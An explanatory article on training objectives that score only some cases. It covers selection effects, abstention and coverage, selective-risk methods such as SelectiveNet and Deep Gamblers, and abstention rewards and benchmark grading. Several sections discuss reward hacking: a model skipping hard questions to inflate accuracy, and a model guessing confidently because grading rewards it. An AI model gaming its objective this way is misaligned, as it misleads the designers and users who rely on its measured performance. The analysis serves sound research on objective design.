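# Training objectives that score only some cases: selection effects, abstention and reward hacking

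## What it means to score only some cases

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a single number, the training objective. The objective often covers only part of what the model does, such as the questions a chatbot answered, the loans a bank approved, or the responses that finished before a length limit. A case is any unit that the objective could score. The scored subset is the set of cases that enter the loss or reward, and the selection rule is whatever determines which cases those are. If the selection rule depends on the model's own behaviour, the model can improve its score by changing which cases count, without becoming more competent.

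Suppose a model is given 100 questions, and it gets the 60 easy ones right 90% of the time and the 40 hard ones right 30% of the time. If it answers everything, it can expect 54 + 12 = 66 correct answers. If it answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones, it can expect 54 correct out of 60, with the same knowledge. Declining to answer is called abstention, and the fraction of cases the model still answers is its coverage.

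| Objective | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over answered questions | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Number correct | 66 | 54 |
| +1 right, −1 wrong, 0 skipped | 66 − 34 = 32 | 54 − 6 = 48 |

The top row is one minus the selective risk, which is the average loss over covered cases only. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) pairs selective risk with a minimum coverage. The last row is a ternary reward, with separate values for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The model's ability is the same in every cell, so which policy scores best depends only on the objective. Skipping hard questions can also raise the score much more than real learning does. If training raised the model's success on hard questions from 30% to 40%, its accuracy when answering everything would rise from 0.66 to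 0.70. Skipping the hard questions instead raises its accuracy on the rest to 0.90, a gain six times as large.

### What a skipped case earns

Leaving a case out of a training objective still effectively assigns it a reward, whose size depends on how the objective combines the scores of the remaining cases.

An omitted case contributes zero to a summed score, and how that zero compares with a right or wrong answer depends on the scale. If every case counts, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ranks models exactly as giving 0 and −1 does, because the two totals on 100 questions always differ by 100. If models can skip questions, the two scales can reward different behavior. Suppose a model would get 66 of the 100 questions right, including 54 of the 60 easy ones. Under the 1/0 scale, it does best by answering everything, which scores 66, while answering only the easy questions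 scores 54. Under the 0/−1 scale, answering everything scores −34, answering only the easy questions scores −6, and answering nothing scores 0, the best total available. An ordinary summed loss behaves like the 0/−1 scale, since mistakes add to the loss and a perfect answer adds nothing, so skipping a case scores the same as answering it perfectly.

When an objective averages only the answered cases, omitting a case has the same effect as answering it and scoring the current average. If n answered cases average m and the model adds one more with score s, the new mean is m + (s − m)/(n + 1), which equals m when s = m. As the model skips more of the cases it is likely to get wrong, m rises, and so does the score a further answer needs to avoid lowering the mean. Answering a question with a 70% chance of success raises the expected mean when the average is 0.66 but lowers it when the average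 is 0.90. The mean also doesn't measure how many questions the model answers, so answering a single question with a 90% chance of success gives the same expected mean as answering many of them. Designers can counter this by requiring a minimum level of coverage or by assigning an explicit score to abstaining, which sets the probability of being right above which answering has the higher expected score.

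The choice between sum and mean also arises within a single response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares several ways to combine losses over tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If the training code averages the losses within each response, a token in a short response affects the model's update more than a token in a long one.

### What decides which cases count

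Sometimes the designer decides in advance which subset to score. As Lambert describes, training code for language models commonly masks the user's prompt so that the model learns only from its own completion. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool. They also masked the retrieved passages, since the model had not written them.

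Cases can also be selected for scoring at random, which does the least damage. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a medical classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and hid half of the labels (the recorded outcomes) at random. Measured accuracy stayed at 75% but became noisier. The same classifier appeared to be 63% accurate when hard cases were more likely to keep their labels, and 85% accurate when easy cases were more likely to keep theirs.

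The outcome itself may determine whether a case is included. Corbin and colleagues also simulated records that kept every positive case but only half of the negative ones. In those records, the share of positive predictions that came true appeared to be 0.86, when it was really 0.75. Training on such records would also distort a model's predictions, because cases with even odds of being positive would appear as positive two-thirds of the time.

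The model's own report or action can also determine which cases are scored. A question may be dropped because the model states low confidence, or a lender may never learn whether an applicant would have repaid because its scoring model put them below the cut-off. This selection can make measured performance too high or too low. Using real hospital records, Corbin and colleagues simulated alerts that advised clinicians against ordering laboratory tests with predictable results. The tests that the model predicted best disappeared from the data, and its measured ability to separate normal from abnormal results fell by up to 20%, although the model had not changed. To correct this, the system withheld a small, known fraction of alerts at random, say 5%, and counted each case kept this way twenty times. This recovered the true figure but added noise, which grows as the fraction shrinks.

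A model's reported confidence can also be deliberately misleading. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an operator can make a model falsely uncertain about a chosen group of users while its overall accuracy stays high.

### Missing constraints and incentives

In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose the designer scores the 60 easy ones and ignores the 40 hard ones, whatever the model does. The model's answers to the hard questions then don't affect its score, so training gives it no incentive to answer them correctly or to skip them. Its behaviour on them changes only through what carries over from training on the easy questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the related point that dimensions nobody measures can stay poor without any malicious agent. Selection by outcome is a partial exception, since it can teach the model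 wrong probabilities even when the model can't affect which cases are selected.

If the model can remove a question from scoring by abstaining, the hard questions matter again. Under accuracy over answered questions, each one it attempts lowers its expected score, so an incentive to skip them is present. Training may or may not lead the model to act on that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful terms for this distinction. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour at better than chance rates, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

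In the simplest experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two quantities that both average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the expected error at that step. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which increases the error now but reduces later error by more. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not adopt this manipulation. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically copied the better-scoring learners over the worse ones, learners in many runs did adopt it, although the loss function was unchanged. Rotating learners among separate copies of the environment removed the effect in this test but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

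Hiding the incentive to select easy cases does not guarantee safety, because retraining a model on cases it selected can make it much worse through feedback alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which can be described in terms of lending. Every applicant would repay, and 10% belong to one group and 90% to another. The model has one parameter, between zero and a fixed ceiling, which raises the predicted chance of repayment for the small group exactly as it lowers it for the large one. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best setting would be zero, which gives everyone a predicted chance of 50%. But any setting above zero rejects the whole large group. The lender then sees outcomes only for the small group, all of whom repay, and retraining pushes the parameter to its ceiling. With a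 ceiling of 3, the average loss on accepted applicants falls from 0.69 to 0.05, while the average over all applicants rises from 0.69 to 2.75. This happens even though each round of retraining takes the accepted applicants as given and never searches for easy cases. The example is contrived and does not show how often such failures occur.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the incentive acts more directly. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. For a language model, an action is usually a token or a whole response. Training samples responses, gives each a reward, and uses these rewards to compute the policy gradient, which determines how to update the model. This calculation finds the direction in parameter space that would make a sampled response more probable and multiplies it by the response's advantage,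 which measures how much better the response did than average. The response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If "I don't know" earns a reward, training reinforces it like any other rewarded response.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, computes the average from several sampled responses to the same question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Jayadas and colleagues consider five responses, with one right answer scored 1 and four wrong ones scored 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. One abstention scored 0 and four wrong answers scored −1 produce the same advantages. On a question that the model keeps getting wrong, GRPO with this ternary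 reward therefore reinforces a lone abstention as strongly as it would a lone correct answer under the 1/0 reward.

If all five responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A response that the designer drops from the batch also adds nothing to the gradient, so here too, omitting a response has the same effect as giving it the group's current mean reward.

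Many training recipes add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. To compute the penalty, they take the current model's outputs, average the log ratio of their probabilities under the current model to their probabilities under a frozen copy of the starting model, and multiply the average by a weight. Outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced add a lot to the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a guard against reward hacking that some recent work leaves out, and Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models switch it off.

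Where the KL penalty remains, it may be too weak to matter for abstention. Suppose the starting model abstains on 1% of hard questions and training would raise that to 50% without changing the relative odds of its other responses. The KL divergence from the starting model would be about 1.6. At a weight of 0.001, the value Jayadas and colleagues use, subtracting the penalty directly from the reward would lower it by 0.0016. The extra abstention would raise the reward by about 0.2 per hard question under the +1/−1/0 scheme, so the weight would have to be over a hundred times larger to cancel the gain.

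### When skipping counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from gaps in the learning environment, such as bugs that let an agent bypass the task, but says the boundary is fuzzy. Skipping hard questions is mostly a way of exploiting a flawed reward, since it breaks no scoring rule.

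*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) classifies a single policy update as inducing reward hacking if the measured reward goes up while the intended reward goes down. Moving from answering every question to answering only the easy ones raises accuracy over answered questions from 0.66 to 0.90. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the designer wanted as many correct answers as possible, the intended reward fell from 66 to 54, so the update induced reward hacking. But the model has done what it should if the designer thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because the intended reward then rose from 32 to 48.

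Accuracy on the answered questions is a poor stand-in for a total score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A model that answers only one easy question has an expected accuracy of 0.90, and a model that answers all sixty easy questions and one hard one has 0.89. Their expected totals are 0.8 and 47.6. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Accuracy and total score are hackable in this sense, because switching from the second model to the first raises accuracy and lowers the total.

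### Honest probabilities and held-out cases

When a model reports a probability instead of an answer, the score has to reward honest reports. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects its best score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score were the absolute difference instead, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by claiming to be certain.

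A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Honest reporting makes the first term zero, but the second depends on the question, and no report can lower it. If the model in the example reports its true chance of being right on each question, its expected score is 0.09 on an easy question and 0.21 on a hard one. It therefore averages 0.138 over all 100 questions and 0.09 over the easy ones. Properness makes honest reporting optimal on each scored question, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from lowering its average by choosing which questions are scored.

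Researchers usually check training by testing the model on held-out cases, which they used neither to train it nor to choose thresholds. The condition on thresholds is easy to break. Pugnana and colleagues describe setting the confidence threshold on a calibration set separate from the training data, so a fair final score needs a third set. Jayadas and colleagues had no extra set, and picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report results.

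Fresh cases catch overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples. Lambert contrasts this with a model that has genuinely improved at a metric that was never quite right, and here fresh cases help much less. A model that has learned to skip hard questions will also skip hard held-out ones and score 0.90 again. The 0.66 appears only in a forced-answer test, where the evaluator makes the model answer the cases it would otherwise skip.

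## Averaging the loss over answered cases

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that can decline to answer. Such a model has two parts. The predictor f produces an answer f(x) for every case x. The selection function g releases that answer when g(x) = 1 and withholds it when g(x) = 0, and some versions let g take values in between, as a probability of answering. Coverage is then E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over all cases. With y as the true answer, selective risk is:

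R(f, g) = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the selective risk in the 100-question example is 0.34 when the model answers every question and 0.10 when it answers only the 60 easy ones.

### Fixing coverage or paying for it

Selective risk alone rewards the model for dropping any case with a chance of error above the current average, and each removal lowers that average. Suppose the easy questions varied in difficulty, with the model's chance of error spread evenly from 5% to 15%. Once the model has dropped the hard questions, its average error is 10%. Half of the easy questions are above that, and dropping them lowers the average to 7.5%. Half of the remaining questions are above 7.5%, and so on, until the model answers only the question it is surest of. Nothing in the formula stops this before coverage reaches zero, where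 the ratio is undefined.

One remedy is to minimise selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. If the minimum is 80%, the model in the example has to answer 20 hard questions along with the 60 easy ones. The expected number of right answers is 54 + 6 = 60 out of 80, a selective risk of 0.25. The designer can instead set a maximum risk and maximise coverage. A limit of 0.25 again gives 80% coverage, while a limit of 0.20 allows 72 answers, of which an expected 57.6 are right. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call the first method the bounded-coverage model and the second the bounded-improvement model. They compare both with an older approach that sets a fixed penalty for each abstention, so that the model answers whenever its expected loss is below that penalty.

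A limit on average risk can permit individual answers that are likely to be wrong. Under the 0.20 limit, the model answers twelve hard questions, each with a 70% chance of being wrong, because its low error rate on the easy ones keeps the average within the limit. Anyone who takes "at most 20% errors" to apply to each answer will be misled.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers usually plot selective risk against coverage. In the example, the curve is flat at 0.10 up to 60% coverage. Above that, selective risk at coverage c is 0.70 − 0.36/c, which reaches 0.34 when the model answers everything. The area under the curve, here about 0.156, summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random.

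The area depends on both how well the predictor answers and how well the selection function ranks the cases. If the selection function chose questions at random, the same predictor's risk would be 0.34 at every coverage, and the area would also be 0.34. If it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the predictor would make no errors up to 66% coverage, and the area would fall to about 0.066. Rabanser splits the gap between real models and this ideal selector into five sources of error, and finds that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, cannot by itself fix a bad ranking. A model that reports 66% confidence on each of the 100 questions is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

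### Answers outside the loss

Franc and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty for abstaining, a coverage floor and a risk limit all lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. For each case, the model finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it if that loss is below a threshold. Cases at the threshold may have to be decided at random. All 40 hard questions in the example have the same expected loss, so the model can meet the 80% floor by answering each with probability one half.

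A model can be optimal without having the best answer everywhere. Predictions on cases that the model always rejects don't affect the selective risk, and Franc and colleagues point out that they "can be arbitrary". Suppose the coverage floor is 60%, and one model would get 30% of the hard questions right while another would get none. Both reach 0.90 accuracy on the easy questions, so the objective scores them equally. If an operator then makes both models answer everything, they score 0.66 and 0.54. Low selective risk is therefore no evidence that a model will perform well if someone later lowers the threshold or removes the option to abstain.

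How the model meets the floor also affects which answers are trained. If it answers each of the 40 hard questions with probability one half, all 40 stay in the loss at half weight. If it always answers the same 20, it still meets the floor, but the objective doesn't train its answers to the other 20.

The theorem assumes a predictor that can pick any answer for any case, so answering rejected cases well doesn't make its other answers worse. A neural network shares its parameters across cases, so learning the rejected ones might make it worse on the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, treat this as a reason to train for a particular coverage. They imagine an exam with one question on each of ten topics, where students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice should get the better grade, but presumably not if the exam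 required all ten answers.

### SelectiveNet's training loss

SelectiveNet is an image classifier (with a variant for numerical prediction) that learns to answer and to abstain at the same time. Its main body feeds three output heads. The prediction head supplies f. The selection head supplies g as a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers when that number exceeds 0.5. An auxiliary head performs the same task as the prediction head during training, and plays no part afterwards. The loss combines them:

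L = α · [selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²] + (1 − α) · auxiliary loss

Here c is the target coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and, for their image experiments, λ to 32.

Minimizing the selective risk trains both the answers and the selection. A small increase in g on one case changes the risk in proportion to that case's loss minus the current selective risk. Gradient descent therefore raises g where the loss is below the selective risk and lowers it where the loss is higher. Without a constraint to prevent this, the model would again end up answering only the cases it is surest of.

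The squared penalty, which applies only when coverage is below the target, discourages the model from answering only the easy questions. In the 100-question example with an 80% floor, doing so would leave coverage 0.20 short and add a penalty of 32 × 0.20² = 1.28, far more than the 0.15 reduction in selective risk. Small shortfalls add little to the loss because the penalty grows with the square of the gap. If error rate is the loss, the sum of selective risk and the penalty is lowest at about 79.1% coverage, slightly under the floor. Coverage can also change on new data, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the cut-off after training, using a separate set of unlabelled images.

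The auxiliary loss is an ordinary average over all the training cases, whichever ones the selection head accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv call the auxiliary head essential. Early in training, the network has not yet built accurate low-level features, so its losses are a poor guide to which images are difficult. They argue that without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a fraction c of the training set too soon and overfit to the wrong fraction. With the auxiliary head, every image helps train the shared body while the network is still learning which images to select.

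Because g can take any value between 0 and 1 during training, the network gives cases more or less weight without dropping any. At inference, it has to either answer or abstain. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) identifies this gap between training and inference and proposes a sampling method that makes yes-or-no selections during training but still lets gradients pass through.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also looked for signs that SelectiveNet neglects the cases it rejects. They trained it for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted its internal representations in two dimensions. Rejected aeroplanes, ships and birds were badly mixed together, while an ordinary classifier kept its classes fairly well apart, even for rejected images. They suggest that SelectiveNet reserves its capacity for the images it will answer. The plot can't show how many answers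 would be wrong, but they also measured the error rate after moving the cut-off so that the same network had to answer 90% of images. It got 2.65% of them wrong, compared with 2.43% for a network trained for 90% coverage. The neglect was therefore mild up to 90% coverage, perhaps because the auxiliary head had kept the rejected images in training. The test left out the hardest tenth of the images, where neglect would probably be greatest.

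### Abstaining as a reserved bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, do without a coverage target in the loss. Their network treats each case as a horse race. It divides a stake of 1 among the m possible answers and a reserve. The share placed on the right answer pays back o times its value, the reserve comes back unchanged, and the shares on wrong answers are lost. Training maximises the average logarithm of the amount left at the end:

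log(o × share on the right answer + reserve)

Suppose o is 2. On an easy question, the model gives one answer a 90% chance and spreads the other 10% thinly. It should bet 0.8 on the likely answer and reserve 0.2, which leaves it with 1.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. On a hard question, where the likeliest answer has a 30% chance, every bet loses money on average, so the model should reserve the whole stake. In general, the model should bet only if some answer has a probability above 1/o. Liu and colleagues prove that o must lie between 1 and m to be useful. Below 1, even a correct bet loses money, and above m, spreading the stake evenly over all the answers returns more than reserving it.

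This fixed payoff removes the incentive to answer only the single surest case, because the model gains by betting on every question where its confidence is high enough. The user sets coverage after training with a cut-off on the reserve, so one network can serve every level of coverage, whereas SelectiveNet needs a new network for each. The value of o still has to be chosen carefully, because when it is low, the network can learn to abstain on every question unless it first trains for a while with an ordinary loss.

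The network also learns less from a case when it puts probability in reserve. Suppose it puts 0.1 on the right answer and 0.9 on wrong ones. Under the usual classification loss, the gradient raises the right answer's score with a strength of 0.9. If the network instead moves 0.8 from the wrong answers into reserve, the strength with o = 2 is only 0.1. The network therefore learns little about the right answer from a hard case on which it already abstains.

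### Learned selection against plain confidence

The obvious alternative to these methods needs no special training. An ordinary classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its user can reject every case whose largest probability is below a cut-off. This method is called softmax response, after the softmax function that produces the probabilities. If those probabilities were right for each individual case, no other score could select cases better.

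The original experiments favoured learned selection. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error rate of 0.32% for SelectiveNet and 0.42% for softmax response, or about 22 mistakes against 29 on 7,000 test images. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, the gap was wider, 0.35% against 0.68%. Liu and colleagues then reported 0.66% for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, compared with 0.86% for SelectiveNet and 1.05% for softmax response. But their network also made fewer errors when it answered every case, 6.12% against 6.79%, so better selection doesn't account for all of the lead. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet had the lower error rate.

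The methods in these comparisons used differently trained networks as well as different selection rules. Later researchers separated the two effects by taking a network trained with a selective loss and replacing its learned selection rule with a threshold on its class probabilities. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. The table gives the percentage of answered images that each network got wrong.

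| Coverage | SelectiveNet, own selection | SelectiveNet, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, own selection | Deep Gamblers, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.06 | 22.06 | 22.39 | 22.39 |
| 90% | 17.66 | 16.40 | 19.33 | 17.03 |
| 70% | 12.14 | 8.90 | 16.06 | 9.03 |
| 50% | 10.38 | 4.18 | 13.54 | 4.40 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 1.10 | 9.50 | 1.10 |

At 50% coverage, SelectiveNet's trained selection head let through more than twice as many errors as a simple cut-off on the same network's probabilities. Reducing coverage from 50% to 10% barely lowered the error rate, so the selection head was hardly ranking the images in that half by how likely the network was to get them wrong.

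Mishra and colleagues trace SelectiveNet's problem to the training loss. The selection head learns to favour images with a low loss, but a network can reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training set. Difficult images that it has memorised then also have a low loss, so they look easy. They also saw signs of overfitting in the training curves for Deep Gamblers. The size of the problem depends on the data. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, SelectiveNet's error at 50% coverage was 15.53% with its own selection and 15.43% with softmax response, a difference well within the noise.

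Their fix, the SYNC loss, adds a penalty for the squared difference between g and the network's largest class probability, raised to an adjustable power. On ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, the error at 50% coverage was 3.25% with SYNC and 4.51% for SelectiveNet with softmax response. At 10% coverage, SelectiveNet with softmax response had the lower error, 0.20% against 0.93% for SYNC. Learned selection can therefore beat a plain cut-off on the largest class probability, but here it did so only after g was trained to track that probability.

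Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They divided each method's error rate by the error rate from always guessing the most common class. On problems with more than two classes, this ratio averaged 0.127 at 70% coverage for softmax response on an ordinary network. It was slightly better, at 0.117, for an ensemble of ten networks that averages their largest class probabilities. The ensemble ranked first at every coverage tested, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied at the top each time. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers were each significantly worse than the top methods at one or more coverages. On two-class problems at 70% coverage, the ratio averaged 0.564 for Deep Gamblers and 0.363 for softmax response. Learned selection takes extra computation and tuning, which these results make hard to justify unless it beats softmax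 response on the data at hand.

A good average can also hide which groups go unanswered. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up no more than about a quarter of the cases, Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods rejected that class disproportionately. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of SelectiveNet's answered cases was only 0.375 times its share of all cases. At that ratio, a group that made up 20% of applicants would make up 7.5% of those who got an automatic decision. Softmax response does not solve this problem. Only two methods kept the rarer class's share of answered cases roughly equal to its share of all cases, and both choose their cut-offs to protect the model's ability to rank the two classes.

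Training for selection may not be possible for the largest models. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such models need large-scale training to avoid overfitting, and that some are proprietary, so outsiders can't retrain them. Softmax response is also hard to apply to captioning, because it can't normalise probabilities over an unlimited set of sentences. Sarkar, Li and colleagues instead use a separate model that represents images and text in a common space. It compares a proposed caption with the captions of similar images from a reference collection, and the system withholds the caption if the match is poor. The captioning model's parameters don't change, so abstaining can't make its answers on the rejected images worse.

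## Putting a price on abstention

A coverage floor limits how often a model can abstain. A designer can instead keep every case in the objective and give abstention its own reward. The size of that reward determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is positive when:

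p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. When the probability of being right is above it, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The table applies it to the 100-question example, where the chance of being right is 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones.

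| Penalty λ | Threshold | Expected reward per hard answer | Total, answering all 100 | Total, answering the easy 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 66 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | −36 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.0 | −240 | 0 |

Once λ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, the model's expected score on the hard questions is higher if it abstains. At λ = 9, its expected score on the easy questions is the same whether it answers or abstains. Unlike the average over answered cases, this objective has a threshold for answering that doesn't depend on how well the model does on other questions. Abstaining on the hard questions therefore doesn't make it better to abstain on the next hardest.

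Many experiments score a wrong answer −1 and vary r, the reward for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is then 2p − 1, and the threshold is (1 + r)/2. In the example, the model should skip the hard questions if r is above −0.4, and the easy ones too if r is above 0.8. Both formulas give the position of the abstention reward between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer, as a fraction of the distance. A reward of 0.5 is three-quarters of the way from −1 to +1, so it gives the same threshold as λ = 3.

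If a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, the threshold is the reward for abstaining. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply this rule while the model is still writing. They trained a small network to estimate, at each token, the chance that the final answer will be right, and they stop the response when the estimate falls below the abstention reward. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the language model Phi-3 got 16% right when it always answered. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

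### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so a model should guess however unsure it is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why models still produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, after training that is supposed to reduce them.

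The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a statement is valid, so errors are unavoidable on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

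Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

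"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. This is Chow's formula solved for the penalty λ, so a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2) and 0.9 gives 9.

However, stated penalties had little effect on 2025 models. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score 0. Some models reasoned about their uncertainty and still answered, so overconfidence alone can't explain the result.

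Exams have long used a milder penalty. The negative-marking prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of multiple-choice scoring, deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with N options. This puts the threshold at 1/N, so a blind guess scores zero on average. But a model that can rule out one option gains by guessing. With four options, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores about 0.07 points on average.

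### Benchmarks that count abstentions

SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, reports an F-score that combines the share of all questions the model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right:

F = 2 × right / (2 × right + 2 × wrong + skipped)

An attempt raises a model's expected score whenever its probability p of being correct is more than about half its current F-score. This is because skipping a question adds 1 to the denominator, while attempting it adds 2 to the denominator and, with probability p, 2 to the numerator. The threshold is lower than the one given in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark and warns that this score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure.

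If the model in the example answers only the easy questions, its F-score is 108/160 = 0.675 and its threshold is about 0.34, so it should skip the hard ones. A weaker model with an F-score of 0.40 should guess whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The metric therefore encourages the weakest models to guess the most. It doesn't reward abstaining on every question, which scores zero.

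*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions. This is the λ = 1 reward, so the threshold is 0.5 for every model. A model that never answered would score 0, and only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored higher. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

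No model came close to abstaining on every question. The lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Answering fewer questions did help, though. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also got about 49% wrong, compared with about 31%. That left GPT-5 with a score of roughly −10. A model can gain by answering less on this index only if it drops answers that have less than a 50% chance of being right, which the penalty is meant to discourage.

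The hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues report alongside the index is much easier to game. It divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get fully right, so a model can bring it to zero by never answering. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low rate of 26% but got only 16% of the questions right.

### Training on a three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *TruthRL* whether training follows these incentives. They used GRPO to train two models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One reward was the +1/−1/0 scheme from the opening example. A binary version also gave −1 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at zero. Under the binary reward, abstention soon almost disappeared, as expected from the argument about guessing.

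They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the results on CRAG for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could consult retrieved documents. Before training, it got 48.8% of the questions right and 43.5% wrong.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
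| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than four points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by six points and wrong answers by less than four. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but their main measure is right answers minus wrong answers, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with the neutral reward.

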